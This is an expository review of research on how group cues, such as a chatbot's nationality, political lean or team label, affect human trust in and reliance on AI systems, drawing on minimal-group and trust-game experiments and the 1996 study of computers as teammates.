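# In-group cues and human trust in AI systems

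## What it means to trust an AI system more than it deserves

People tend to trust members of their own groups more than they trust outsiders. In psychology, an in-group is a group that a person sees themselves as belonging to, and an out-group is one that they don't. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also appear to belong to groups. A group cue is any signal of such membership, such as a chatbot's American or Chinese maker, its conservative or liberal reputation, its regional accent, or the logo of the user's employer. Such cues can affect trust. *When AI is (not) in your camp*, which covers five studies and 3,293 people in the United States and Germany, reports that conservatives trust conservative chatbots more and liberals trust liberal ones more.

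If two assistants give the same answers to the same questions, but one is labelled as coming from the user's own country and the other from a rival, any difference in trust must come from the label. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) came close to testing this case in *The persuasive power of large language models*. They told some of their 403 American participants to expect DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and the rest to expect ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Everyone in fact talked to GPT-4o, a model from the American company OpenAI. Before the conversation, participants who expected the American system gave it more credit for good intentions than those who expected the Chinese one, but did not think it more capable. In the three-round debate that followed, the "American" system changed participants' minds no more than the "Chinese" one did.

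### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most psychologists define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to act in a certain way. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, apply this definition to machines. Some philosophers object that trust requires goodwill and commitment from the other party, so a person can rely on an AI system, as on a chair, but cannot trust it. Everett and colleagues reply that people may treat AI systems as trustworthy or untrustworthy agents even if the philosophers are right. They cite an experiment in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This reply is enough for the study of group cues, which concerns how people react. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire.

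Reliance is what a person does with a system's output, such as accepting an answer or skipping a check. Reliability is how often the system is right, or does what it should, on a given kind of task. Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and the system's reliability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives the usual names for the two failures of calibration, which are over-reliance, or accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice.

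In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. They distinguish several notions, including warranted trust, which is caused by the system's trustworthiness and would fall if the system became worse. If a user trusts an assistant because of the flag on its home page, and the assistant happens to be very good, the level of trust is about right, but only by luck. It would stay the same if the assistant deteriorated. A group cue can therefore do damage even if it doesn't make trust too high today.

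How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 case in which information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) told interviewers that AI was terrible at mathematics but that they used it anyway, because nobody else was available at two in the morning. Saving time and reducing workload are also ordinary reasons to rely on a system (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025), and neither requires much trust in it. The review *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) cites an experiment in which assertive phrasing raised reliance on AI without changing trust, though another experiment found no direct effect on reliance. Everett and colleagues also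 report the reverse, where people say they trust a system but then don't use it.

A questionnaire cannot show whether a group cue changes behaviour. Raees and Papangelis note that people can express high trust in a system that aligns with them without showing that they rely on it appropriately. This could easily happen with a system that shares the user's group.

### Goodwill and competence

People can trust a system's competence, expecting that it can do the job, or its goodwill, expecting that it means well and deals honestly. Liu and colleagues used a questionnaire that measures the two separately, calling them functionality trust and human-like trust. One item for human-like trust is whether the system "likely cares about our well-being". The two kinds of trust can differ sharply. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons, which many people distrust on moral grounds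 even where the weapons might outperform soldiers.

A group cue seems more likely to change how much goodwill people attribute to a system than how competent they think it is. Knowing who made a system tells a person much more about whose interests it might serve than about how capable it is. An American can think a Chinese model is excellent and still wonder whose interests it serves. Liu and colleagues found roughly this pattern, although their set-up may have contributed to it, because the introduction described both models as state-of-the-art and could have left little room for the label to affect judgments of competence. The pattern is also not general, since some groups have a reputation for particular skills, and a cue that evokes such a reputation could well shift expectations of competence.

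Of the kinds of trust that *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured, only trust in competence predicted reliance. The link was modest (a standardised coefficient of 0.21) and only just statistically significant, so the finding is tentative. If it holds up, a cue that makes a system seem friendlier but no more able might change what people say about the system without much changing how far they rely on it.

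A null result may also depend on how a study measures trust. Everett and colleagues point out that a widely used scale of trust in automation combines "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity" into one score. If a cue changes only the answers to the integrity items, averaging them with the rest shrinks the effect, and a small study may miss it.

### Isolating the effect of the cue

The causal question is how much trust or reliance changes when the group cue varies and everything else, including the system's performance, stays fixed. Random assignment accounts for differences between participants, but researchers must still choose which conditions to compare, and many studies leave out one that they need.

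An in-group gain is how much an in-group cue raises trust compared with no cue, and an out-group penalty is how much an out-group cue lowers it. A study that compares only the in-group and out-group conditions measures the sum of the two. The figures below are invented average trust ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Invented study | In-group cue | No cue | Out-group cue | In-group gain | Out-group penalty |
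|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.4 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

All four studies have the same gap of 0.6, but the middle column shows that they call for different responses. In study A, people place extra trust in their own side's system, so the worry is over-reliance. In study B, they treat their own side's system like any other and trust the outsider's less, so they are more likely to ignore good advice. In study D, both labels lower trust, so a company that advertised its shared identity with its users would lose trust.

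Because Liu and colleagues had no unlabelled condition, the difference they found in human-like trust could be a preference for American systems, wariness of Chinese ones, or some of each. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had a neutral condition but no group that was told ChatGPT was on its side. They had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT after seeing either a blank screen or a message about the chatbot's bias. On a five-point scale, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points in the blank-screen group and by 0.86 among people who had read the strongest warning that ChatGPT was biased against their own party, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The out-party warnings also reduced persuasion relative to a group that read about bias in no particular political direction, so it is unlikely that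 any mention of bias would have had the same effect. The experiment is good evidence that people are less persuaded by a chatbot they have been told is biased against their party, but it cannot show whether favourable bias would make it more persuasive.

Experiments between people differ on how much of the gap between in-group and out-group treatment is a gain for the in-group and how much is a penalty for the out-group. Imagawa et al. (2026), in *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, told 287 participants that they had been grouped by their choice between paintings, an arbitrary division that psychologists call a minimal group. Participants then chose between a safe payment and a larger one that depended on a partner's cooperation. They cooperated 78% of the time with a partner from their own group, 71% with one whose group they did not know and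 66% with one from the other group. The in-group gain was therefore seven percentage points and the out-group penalty five, though the researchers had not expected the penalty and warn that it may be chance. In *Playing nice in the sandbox*, a 2020 experiment that also used painting preferences, average trust was 0.573 towards the in-group, 0.559 towards a random player and 0.455 towards the out-group, so almost the whole gap was an out-group penalty. But the random-player round came before the groups existed, so anything else that changed between rounds could also have affected the comparison.

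The middle condition, which gives no group cue, is hard to design. Americans may assume that an unlabelled chatbot is American. The no-cue condition then works as a second in-group condition, and the data will not show a real gain in trust from the in-group cue.

### When more trust is a mistake

Even when an experiment clearly shows that an in-group cue raises trust, it does not prove that people trust the system too much. People who trusted a good system too little may trust it about the right amount once they see the cue. To tell whether the cue causes too much trust, an experimenter has to vary the system's reliability as well as the cue and see whether the cue makes people accept more wrong answers.

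Suppose reviewers accept 80% of an assistant's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and an in-group label raises those figures to 90% and 60%. If 90 of every 100 answers are right, the label leads reviewers to accept nine more right answers and two more wrong ones. Many organisations would accept that trade-off. If only 50 are right, the label leads reviewers to accept five more right answers and ten more wrong ones. The label affects reviewers in the same way in both cases, but how much harm it does depends on how accurate the assistant is.

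In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that was either warm or neutral in style. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned at random, so one person might read that bottlenose dolphins were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror (right) and another that Asian elephants were (wrong). Participants could look things up elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded whether they did. Warmth made participants more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Warmth is not a group cue, but the same design with a team or national label in its place would test whether group cues lead people to trust an AI system more than it deserves.

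A person who already thought the answer was elephants, and then agrees with a chatbot that gives the same answer, may not have relied on it. Raees and Papangelis found that in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed, researchers therefore collected an answer both before and after showing the advice. Researchers can then look only at cases where the person and the machine initially disagreed, and count how often the person switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

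### How large an effect is

Studies in this field often state the size of a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals differ. Liu and colleagues report d = 0.26 for the difference in human-like trust between the "American" and "Chinese" models. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a random person from the higher group outscores a random person from the lower one with probability Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For d = 0.26 that is about 57%, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.3 points (an invented figure), the gap between the averages would be about a third of a point. One can infer very little about any single user from an effect of that size, but it could still matter to a company with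 a hundred million users.

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none, so Liu and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too close to zero to matter. They set the limit at d = 0.28, the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. The label's effect on functionality trust was clearly within that limit, and the data were about twenty times more likely if the label had no effect on this kind of trust than if it had one. A sample of that size could still miss an effect of 0.1.

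### From a cue to a missed error

A label can harm someone only after several steps. The person must first notice the cue, and Liu and colleagues excluded 40 of their 443 initial participants for failing to recall what they had read about the model. The person must then see the system as a member of their in-group or an out-group, but someone can read that a chatbot is American and still think of it as a tool. That categorisation must create an expectation about the system's goodwill, competence or both, and the expectation must change how much the person relies on the system. The process seems to have stopped before the last step in the national-label experiment, where participants expected less goodwill from the "Chinese" model but still moved towards its arguments.

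If reliance does change, experience may still correct it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with assistants that argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the consistently helpful assistant 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Participants without feedback could not tell which assistant deserved their trust, so they would have had little basis for correcting a first impression from a label. The last step is the missed error, in which a person accepts from an in-group system a wrong answer they would have caught in an unlabelled one. These errors matter most when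 nobody else will check the answer.

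## Why people favour members of arbitrary groups

Americans who credit an "American" chatbot with better intentions may be reacting to trade disputes, news about surveillance or their opinions of Chinese companies more than to shared membership itself. To isolate the effect of membership, psychologists invent groups that have no history. The usual method comes from experiments on schoolboys in Bristol in the early 1970s.

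### The minimal group experiments

Earlier research on group conflict studied real contests. At holiday camps run by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, two groups of boys competed under rules that let only one group win. Tajfel and Turner (1979) argue that open conflict of this kind is often sufficient to make people act as members of opposing groups but isn't necessary, and cite the Bristol experiments as evidence.

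The experiments in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971) removed the ordinary reasons for favouring one person over another. The boys estimated how many dots they saw, and the researchers then told each boy that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". Hornsey (2008) recounts in *Social identity theory* that the labels only appeared to depend on the estimates. In another version, the boys chose between paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky, and the researchers again assigned the groups at random.

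Each boy then worked alone, dividing money between two other boys. He knew them only by a code number and a group, so he could not reward a friend or punish a rival. He never allocated money to himself. The groups ended with the experiment, so he had no future with his group to consider.

He made each decision by choosing one column from a printed table, or matrix. The table below shows every second column of a typical thirteen-column matrix, with two extra rows for the arithmetic.

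| Points for | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of own group | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| Member of other group | 1 | 5 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| *Total* | 8 | 14 | 20 | 26 | 32 | 38 | 44 |
| *Own group's lead* | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −6 |

A boy who cares about fairness picks 13 each. The right-hand end gives the most to his own group's member (19) and has the largest total (44), so he should choose it if he wants either in-group profit or joint profit. He would choose the left-hand end only to get the maximum difference in his own group's favour. His group's member then receives 7 points instead of a possible 19, but gets 6 more than the other group's member.

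This matrix cannot separate in-group profit from joint profit, so the researchers used others that could. In one, the points for the boy's own group fall from 19 to 7 as those for the other group rise from 1 to 25. A boy seeking in-group profit or maximum difference would choose 19 and 1, while a boy seeking joint profit would choose 7 and 25, which total 32 instead of 20.

A single choice is still ambiguous, because someone who picks 11 and 9 may like columns near the middle. Researchers therefore present each matrix again with the rows swapped. In the swapped version of the table above, the right-hand end gives 25 to the boy's own group and 19 to the other, so it has the largest in-group profit, total and lead. If a boy doesn't care about the lead, he should choose the same position both times. His "pull score" for maximum difference is the number of columns between his choice and the right-hand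 end in the original version, minus the same number in the swapped version. Suppose he chooses 12 and 11 in the original, seven columns from the end, and 17 and 15 in the swapped version, four columns from the end. His score is 7 − 4 = 3. A boy who always divides the points equally scores 6 − 6 = 0, and one who always picks the largest total scores 0 − 0 = 0.

Pull scores range from −12 to 12. *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans* (Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues, 2025) uses three. The first measures the pull of maximum difference against in-group and joint profit, as in this example. The other two group in-group profit and maximum difference together as "favouritism". One measures the pull of favouritism against fairness, and the other measures it against joint profit.

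The boys in Bristol favoured their own group when handing out both rewards and penalties. In a second series of experiments, Tajfel and colleagues compared three possible motives. Maximising the two groups' combined profit had no significant influence on the boys' choices, while maximising their own group's profit had some. Maximising their own group's lead over the other group had the clearest influence, even when it meant less money for their own group.

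People can favour their in-group on average even if many of their choices are even-handed. In *Utilitarianism in minimal-group decision making is less common than equality-based morality*, participants who had joined a Klee or a Kandinsky group allocated points that would make a task shorter and easier for other students. They could divide the points equally, maximise the overall benefit, or put their own group ahead. They were more inclined to divide the points equally than to maximise the overall benefit.

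The basic result has held up well. Lemyre refers to more than 20 experiments in which merely assigning people to a group produced favouritism under certain conditions. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed experiments since 1970 and found the strongest evidence for the effect of priming norms, which means reminding participants of a rule of conduct before they choose. If such a reminder can change how much people discriminate, there is no fixed amount of favouritism that would carry over from the laboratory to an office.

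It is also unclear how widespread the effect is across cultures, and whether it is closely related to loyalty to real groups. Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) designed a study to address both questions, the Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*. They planned to recruit more than 200 participants in each of more than 50 nations and compare bias towards an arbitrary group with bias towards a cousin and towards a fellow national. The comparison with nationality is directly relevant to AI because it could show whether the minimal group effect is a good guide to how people react to a national label.

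### Self-image or expected return

According to social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner developed partly in response to these results, people draw some of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. A boy who has just become an "overestimator" knows nothing good about overestimators, and the matrices give him his only chance to put them ahead. This explains why he might prefer a 6-point lead over the "underestimators" to a larger payment for his own group, since only a lead makes his group better than the other.

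If favouritism serves self-image, favouring one's group should raise self-esteem, and people with low self-esteem should do more of it. According to Rivera (2024), a 1998 review found more support for the first prediction than for the second. In 2000, a meta-analysis of 34 studies found that people with high self-esteem showed more favouritism than people with low self-esteem. This finding is evidence against the version of the theory in which people favour their group to repair a poor self-image. It is weaker evidence against the broader claim that people like to think well of their groups, because confident people may extend their good opinion of themselves to the group.

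The original design left room for a rival explanation. No boy could pay himself, but the other boys were making the same kind of decisions, and his earnings depended on theirs. An overestimator may have assumed that other overestimators would favour their own group, and so favoured it too.

A participant's generosity could not change what he received in a single anonymous round, so this explanation needs a further step, which Yamagishi and Mifune (2009) supply in *Social exchange and solidarity*. In ordinary life, people who help members of their group gain a good reputation, which makes others in the group more willing to help them. Losing that reputation is usually worse than missing a chance to take without giving. People therefore cooperate within a group by default, and stop only when it is obvious that cooperation will bring no return. Psychologists call this account bounded generalised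 reciprocity. It is generalised because the return can come from anyone in the group, and bounded because people don't expect it from outsiders.

The two accounts make different predictions when a person knows that they share a group with someone but the other party doesn't. The person can still take pride in the group, but can't expect special treatment from a fellow member who is unaware of the connection.

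Margaret Foddy, Michael Platow and Toshio Yamagishi used this difference in *Group-Based Trust in Strangers* (2009). Their participants chose between two strangers, each of whom had the same sum of money and complete control over how to share it. One stranger came from the participant's own university or field of study, and the other from a different one. Participants strongly preferred the in-group stranger, even when their own group had the less flattering stereotype. The preference disappeared when they believed that the stranger did not know their group. They seem to have expected fair or generous treatment from someone who recognised them as a fellow member, without thinking that members of their group were better people in general.

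The pattern also appears in minimal groups. Suzuki, Konno and Yamagishi (2007), in *In-group bias in trusting behavior*, ran a similar experiment with 81 people and found that participants preferred the in-group allocator only when the allocator would know the recipient's group. Platow, Foddy and colleagues, in *Two experimental tests of trust in in-group strangers*, found that shared knowledge mattered in both existing and minimal groups, even when participants could decline to trust anyone.

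Yamagishi and Mifune tested cooperation by dividing 133 first-year students at Hokkaido University into Klee and Kandinsky groups. Each student received 100 yen (about one US dollar) in each of six rounds and decided how much to give to a new partner, who faced the same choice. The experimenter doubled whatever was given. This is a form of prisoner's dilemma, because both players do well if both give, but each earns more by keeping the money whatever the other does. In two rounds the student didn't know the partner's group. In two more, both players knew each other's groups, and in the final two the student knew the partner's group but the partner didn't know the student's.

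When both players knew, men gave 14 yen more to an in-group partner than to a partner of unknown group, and women gave 10 yen more. Both also expected more from the in-group partner. When only the student knew, this expectation disappeared and women treated the two groups alike, but men still favoured their own group (d = 0.46). The researchers had run separate sessions for men and women because they suspected that groups of men would be more prone to rivalry, so the men's bias may not appear in mixed-sex sessions.

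Other experiments have also found favouritism that social identity theory could explain but expected reciprocity could not. Kajiwara, Myowa and Mifune (2022) had 176 students at Kyoto University make similar choices with hypothetical money. Favouritism was d = 0.67 when both players knew they shared a group and d = 0.41 when the partner did not know. Haque and Hackel (2025), in *Beyond Reciprocity*, report that participants trusted in-group members more even though members of both groups offered similar expected payoffs, and that shared awareness of the group increased the difference.

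In *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, Makimura and Yamagishi repeated an earlier experiment using groups whose members interacted over time instead of minimal groups, and found results that neither explanation predicted. For instance, favouritism appeared even when control over rewards was one-way. Most groups that matter for AI, such as a workplace or a political party, are more like these ongoing groups than minimal groups.

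People probably favour strangers in their own group largely because they expect favours in return, although this doesn't explain all of the favouritism. Removing shared knowledge of group membership reduces favouritism in almost every experiment and sometimes eliminates it.

### What the two accounts imply for a machine

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant the same team name as its users. If social identity theory is right, users who see the assistant as a team member have a reason to think well of it, regardless of what information it has about them, because its success reflects well on the team. The effect should be strongest among people who care most about the team and absent among those who see the assistant as equipment.

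If people favour their own group because they expect favours in return, a team label should increase trust in an assistant only when users believe that it knows which team they are on and will treat teammates better. A machine with no stake in any group has no reputation to protect and nothing to gain from a favour, so a user who thinks this through should give it no extra trust.

Many users will not think it through, and their habit of cooperating within groups could easily extend to a machine labelled as part of their group. Users may also have the developer in mind. An American who expects an American company to build its chatbot to serve American interests is expecting favourable treatment, and that expectation makes sense even if the chatbot has no loyalties. A chatbot that remembers its user's politics from earlier conversations also meets the condition of shared knowledge.

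An experimenter could separate the explanations by giving everyone an assistant with the same in-group label and telling half of them that it has no information about who they are. If the label raises trust equally in both halves, people are unlikely to be trusting the assistant because they expect favours in return. If it raises trust only when the assistant has information about the user's group, a company could weaken the effect by making clear that the assistant treats all users alike.

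### From dividing money to trusting

Dividing money between two strangers involves no risk to the person doing it, so the original matrices measure favouritism and not trust. To study trust, researchers often use the trust game, described in *Member-to-member generalisation in trust behaviour* (Vermue, Meleady and Seger, 2019). One player, the trustor, receives some money and decides how much to send to another, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return.

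Suppose the trustor has 10 tokens and sends 6. The experimenter triples them, so the trustee receives 18. If the trustee returns 9, the trustor finishes with 13 tokens and the trustee with 9. If the trustee keeps everything, the trustor finishes with 4. More generally, a trustor who sends x tokens and gets back a share r of the tripled amount ends up with

10 − x + 3rx

tokens. Sending money pays if r is greater than one third. A trustor who expects in-group members to return half and outsiders to return a quarter should therefore send all 10 tokens to an in-group member, for an expected 15, and nothing to an outsider, who would return only 7.5. A moderate difference in expectations can produce a large difference in behaviour when the expectations fall on either side of the break-even point.

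Vermue and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted in-group members more, whether the groups were racial, national, religious or minimal. People also adjust what they send after good and bad experiences with earlier partners.

A trustor may send money out of generosity or a taste for risk, so the amount sent doesn't measure trust alone. Researchers can check for generosity with a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. If someone gives equally to both groups as a dictator but sends more to the in-group as a trustor, they probably expect more back from it. Foddy, Platow and Yamagishi's experiment avoided the problem because participants gave nothing and only chose which allocator's decision to accept.

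A trustee can always return the money, so the game measures whether people expect the other player to be willing to. It is therefore a good analogue of trust in an AI system's goodwill, but it shows much less about whether people would expect an in-group system to answer a medical question correctly.

The largest summary of this research is *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu. It combines trust games with other games in which helping someone means giving something up. Overall, people cooperated more with in-group than out-group members (d = 0.32). If cooperation scores for both groups followed bell curves of equal spread, a randomly chosen decision about an in-group member would be more cooperative than one about an out-group member about 59% of the time.

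Favouritism was weaker where the players did not depend on each other, as in dictator games (d = 0.19), than where they did (d = 0.42). It was stronger when both players knew about the shared group than when only one did, and when they decided at the same time rather than taking turns. A player who moves second has already seen the other's choice, so the difference in timing is expected if favouritism depends on guesses about what the other player will do. These differences fit the reciprocity account. But the smaller effect that remains in dictator games is hard to attribute to any direct return, and social identity theory predicts it.

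An AI user's results depend on the system, but the system gains or loses nothing from what the user does, so the user is in neither position. Users' dependence on AI does not justify using 0.42 as a forecast for it, because the dependence in those games was mutual.

In one of several additional tests, Balliet, Wu and De Dreu compared natural groups, such as nationalities, with groups that experimenters had created. Other experiments with economic games suggest that discrimination is strongest between groups that are socially or geographically distinct. The minimal group results show that people can favour an in-group without any history behind it, but not that history is unimportant. A real national or party label may also bring stereotypes and conflicts of interest that separately affect trust.

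### Favouring one's own without hostility to others

People can treat their in-group better than an out-group without any ill will. Someone may, for example, do favours for colleagues and treat everyone else with ordinary politeness. Marilynn Brewer argued in 1999 that attachment to one's own group is separate from hostility to others and doesn't imply it. Many earlier researchers, including Tajfel and Turner, had regarded the two as aspects of a single phenomenon.

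The students at Hokkaido University fit Brewer's description. They gave out-group partners about as much as they gave partners whose group they didn't know, so the whole difference came from giving more to the in-group. Yamagishi and Mifune had expected men to punish the out-group but found no evidence that they did. *In-group favoritism in cooperation* reaches the same conclusion across the wider literature.

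Some experiments, however, have found an out-group penalty. Imagawa and colleagues found signs of one alongside an in-group gain, and in the 2020 experiment with painting preferences the penalty made up almost the entire gap. The Bristol boys' preference for maximum difference is also hard to explain as mere kindness to their own group, since it left that group with less. The experiments may disagree partly because the matrices show both groups' payments side by side, which invites comparison, whereas a student deciding how much to give one partner sees no rival's payment.

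If people treat AI systems as the Hokkaido students treated one another, labelling a system as foreign or rival should reduce trust in it only slightly. But games between anonymous students involve no real enemies, so the results are weak evidence that people will treat a chatbot from a hostile country, or from a party they detest, like an unlabelled one.

### Favouritism without groups

A recent challenge to the minimal group experiment is that either of two facts could cause the favouritism. When researchers tell a participant that another person is also in the Klee group, the participant learns both that they share a group and that they made the same choice. Tajfel and Turner thought explicit reference to groups was essential, and Billig and Tajfel had written in 1973 that merely adding the word "group" to the instructions radically changed how participants understood the situation.

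Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey removed the groups in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, which reports seven preregistered experiments with more than 1,400 people in the United Kingdom. According to the University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), participants chose between paintings, estimated numbers of dots or flipped a coin. Without any mention of groups, they then allocated money to one other person, knowing only what that person had chosen or how the coin had landed.

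Participants still favoured people whose result matched their own. In the experiments that used matrices, pull scores showed similar kinds of strategy to those in the classic procedure. In three other experiments with a simpler task, participants gave 43.1% more money on average after a match than after a mismatch. *Group bias and discrimination* (Ramsey, 2025) also describes a direct comparison between 238 people who did the coin task with groups and another 238 who did it without them. The two versions produced similar kinds of results.

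Deschrijver and Ramsey suggest that noticing a difference may produce a small conflict signal in the brain, along with negative feelings, and that sameness may feel better. Their experiments did not test that mechanism. A defender of social identity theory could reply that people who learn that a stranger's coin landed the same way may spontaneously think of themselves and the stranger as a group. This is hard to rule out, but it defines a group so loosely that almost any similarity would count. Ramsey thinks groups and identity still matter, but that researchers need to separate their effects from those of simple sameness. The results are also hard for the reciprocity account to explain, because the other person had no opportunity to return the favour.

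The effect of a shared label is harder to separate from the effect of similarity in studies of AI than in studies of laboratory teams. Zhuang and colleagues found that people also favour an AI agent that appears to have made the same dot estimate as they did. A conservative chatbot shares a label with a conservative user, but it will usually share many of the user's opinions too, and the user may like it for agreeing with them. If a company removes the label but not the agreement, users may trust the chatbot as much as before.

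## Experiments that put people and machines on the same team

Members of a team share a name and usually succeed or fail together, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them trust one another. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, separated these factors in an experiment with 56 university students and a desktop computer.

### The blue team in the desert

Nass and colleagues told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" and would work with a teammate called the "blue computer". They told each of the other students that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". They also varied interdependence, meaning whether one party's outcome depended on the other's performance. They told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that only their own work would count. The experiment paired each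 label with each type of evaluation (a 2×2 design), so the researchers could measure the two effects separately.

The task was the Desert Survival Problem, in which people rank 12 items by their importance for survival in a desert. The list included a flashlight, a loaded pistol, a cosmetic mirror and two quarts of vodka. Each student ranked the items, saw the computer's ranking, exchanged typed comments with the computer about every item and then made a final ranking. The measure of conformity was how close this final ranking came to the computer's.

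The computer's ranking rearranged the student's own. If a student ranked an item second, for example, the computer ranked it fifth. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer's comments were the same in all conditions. The ranking was not based on any knowledge of deserts, so students who moved towards it were not responding to expertise, although some of the comments may have been persuasive.

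| Measure | Team label: F | Team label: d | Shared evaluation: F | Shared evaluation: d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of being a team | 0.88 | 0.25 | 12.46 | 0.94 |
| Similarity to the computer | 0.02 | 0.04 | 10.64 | 0.87 |
| Cooperation | 0.02 | 0.04 | 27.90 | 1.41 |
| Openness to influence | 0.02 | 0.04 | 14.34 | 1.01 |
| Quality of the information | 0.96 | 0.26 | 8.62 | 0.78 |
| Friendliness of the information | 0.62 | 0.21 | 4.92 | 0.59 |
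| Conformity of the final ranking | 0.23 | 0.13 | 10.80 | 0.88 |

F compares the variation between conditions with the variation among people in the same condition. It averages about 1 when a condition makes no difference, and in this experiment it had to exceed about 4 to be statistically significant. The d values are converted from F, assuming 28 students on each side of each comparison. F does not indicate which side scored higher, so the d values for the label could be positive or negative.

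Students who expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer scored higher on every measure. They felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better, and moved their own rankings further towards the computer's. These effects are several times larger than the difference in human-like trust between the "American" and "Chinese" chatbots (d = 0.26).

The colour label had no significant effect on any measure, even though the comparison should have favoured it. Participants could easily see a green computer as belonging to another team, so any difference would have combined an in-group gain with an out-group penalty. Some later accounts still credit the colour. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of research on conversational agents, lists as a finding that people cooperate more with a computer when colour marks it as their partner, but in the blue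 team experiment only the shared evaluation had that effect.

### Why 56 students cannot settle the question

Nass and colleagues argued that their sample was not too small to detect an effect of the label. They pointed to the strong results for shared evaluation, which suggested that their measures were reliable, and to the F values for the label, which were all below 1. Neither argument works, because in a small sample reliable measures can detect a large effect and still miss a modest one, and a modest effect often produces an F below 1.

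With 28 students on each side, the standard error of d is about

√(1/28 + 1/28) ≈ 0.27

and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.54 in either direction. If the label raised team feeling, the interval runs from −0.29 to 0.79. For conformity it runs from −0.41 to 0.66. The average in-group favouritism that Balliet, Wu and De Dreu found between people, d = 0.32, lies comfortably inside both. If the blue label had a true effect of that size, an experiment like this one would detect it only about one time in five, and F would fall below 1 about two times in five. To detect it four times in five, the researchers would have needed roughly 300 students.

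Seven low values, three of them very close to zero, are more persuasive than one, but they are not independent. The same 56 people supplied all of them, and some questions, such as how much the student wanted to reach agreement with the computer, counted towards more than one measure. The experiment is decent evidence that the label mattered less than the shared evaluation. It makes a large label effect unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible.

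Nass and colleagues also suggest that a label might work only when it leads people to feel interdependent. This fits the reciprocity account of minimal groups, in which people favour their own group because they expect its members to favour them. A student who has just heard that only individual work counts has little reason to expect anything from a blue computer. If the suggestion is right, the label should have had a larger effect on students who were evaluated together with the computer. There was no sign of this in the data (F = 0.37 for team feeling and 0.01 for conformity), but the estimate of this combined effect is twice as uncertain as the estimate for the label alone, so the result is very weak evidence against the suggestion.

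### Computers as social actors

The experiment belongs to a line of research called "computers are social actors", whose central claim is that people automatically apply social rules to computers without believing that computers are human. Earlier studies had reported, for example, that people apply gender stereotypes to computers with male or female voices and rate a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asks for the rating. The usual method is to take an experiment from social psychology, replace one of the people with a computer and test whether the result still holds.

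By that standard the 1996 result is mixed. Nass and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people wore badges with their team's name and sat in a room labelled with it. Messages from team members then influenced them more, even though the messages were identical in every condition. A similar label had no detectable effect when the teammate was a computer. Nass and colleagues still conclude that teaming with a computer has the same effects as teaming with a person. However, all 56 students in their own experiment worked with a computer, so the conclusion relies on a resemblance to other researchers' findings rather than a direct comparison with human teams.

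Some of these reactions may also have faded. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment as closely as possible. In the original, 20 students gave the computer an average score of 5.6 when they rated it on that same computer and 4.5 when they rated it on an identical computer in another room. In the replication, 132 people gave an average of 5.7 in both cases (d = −0.03). Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new, but acknowledges that people may now assume computers are connected to each other and so be polite to both.

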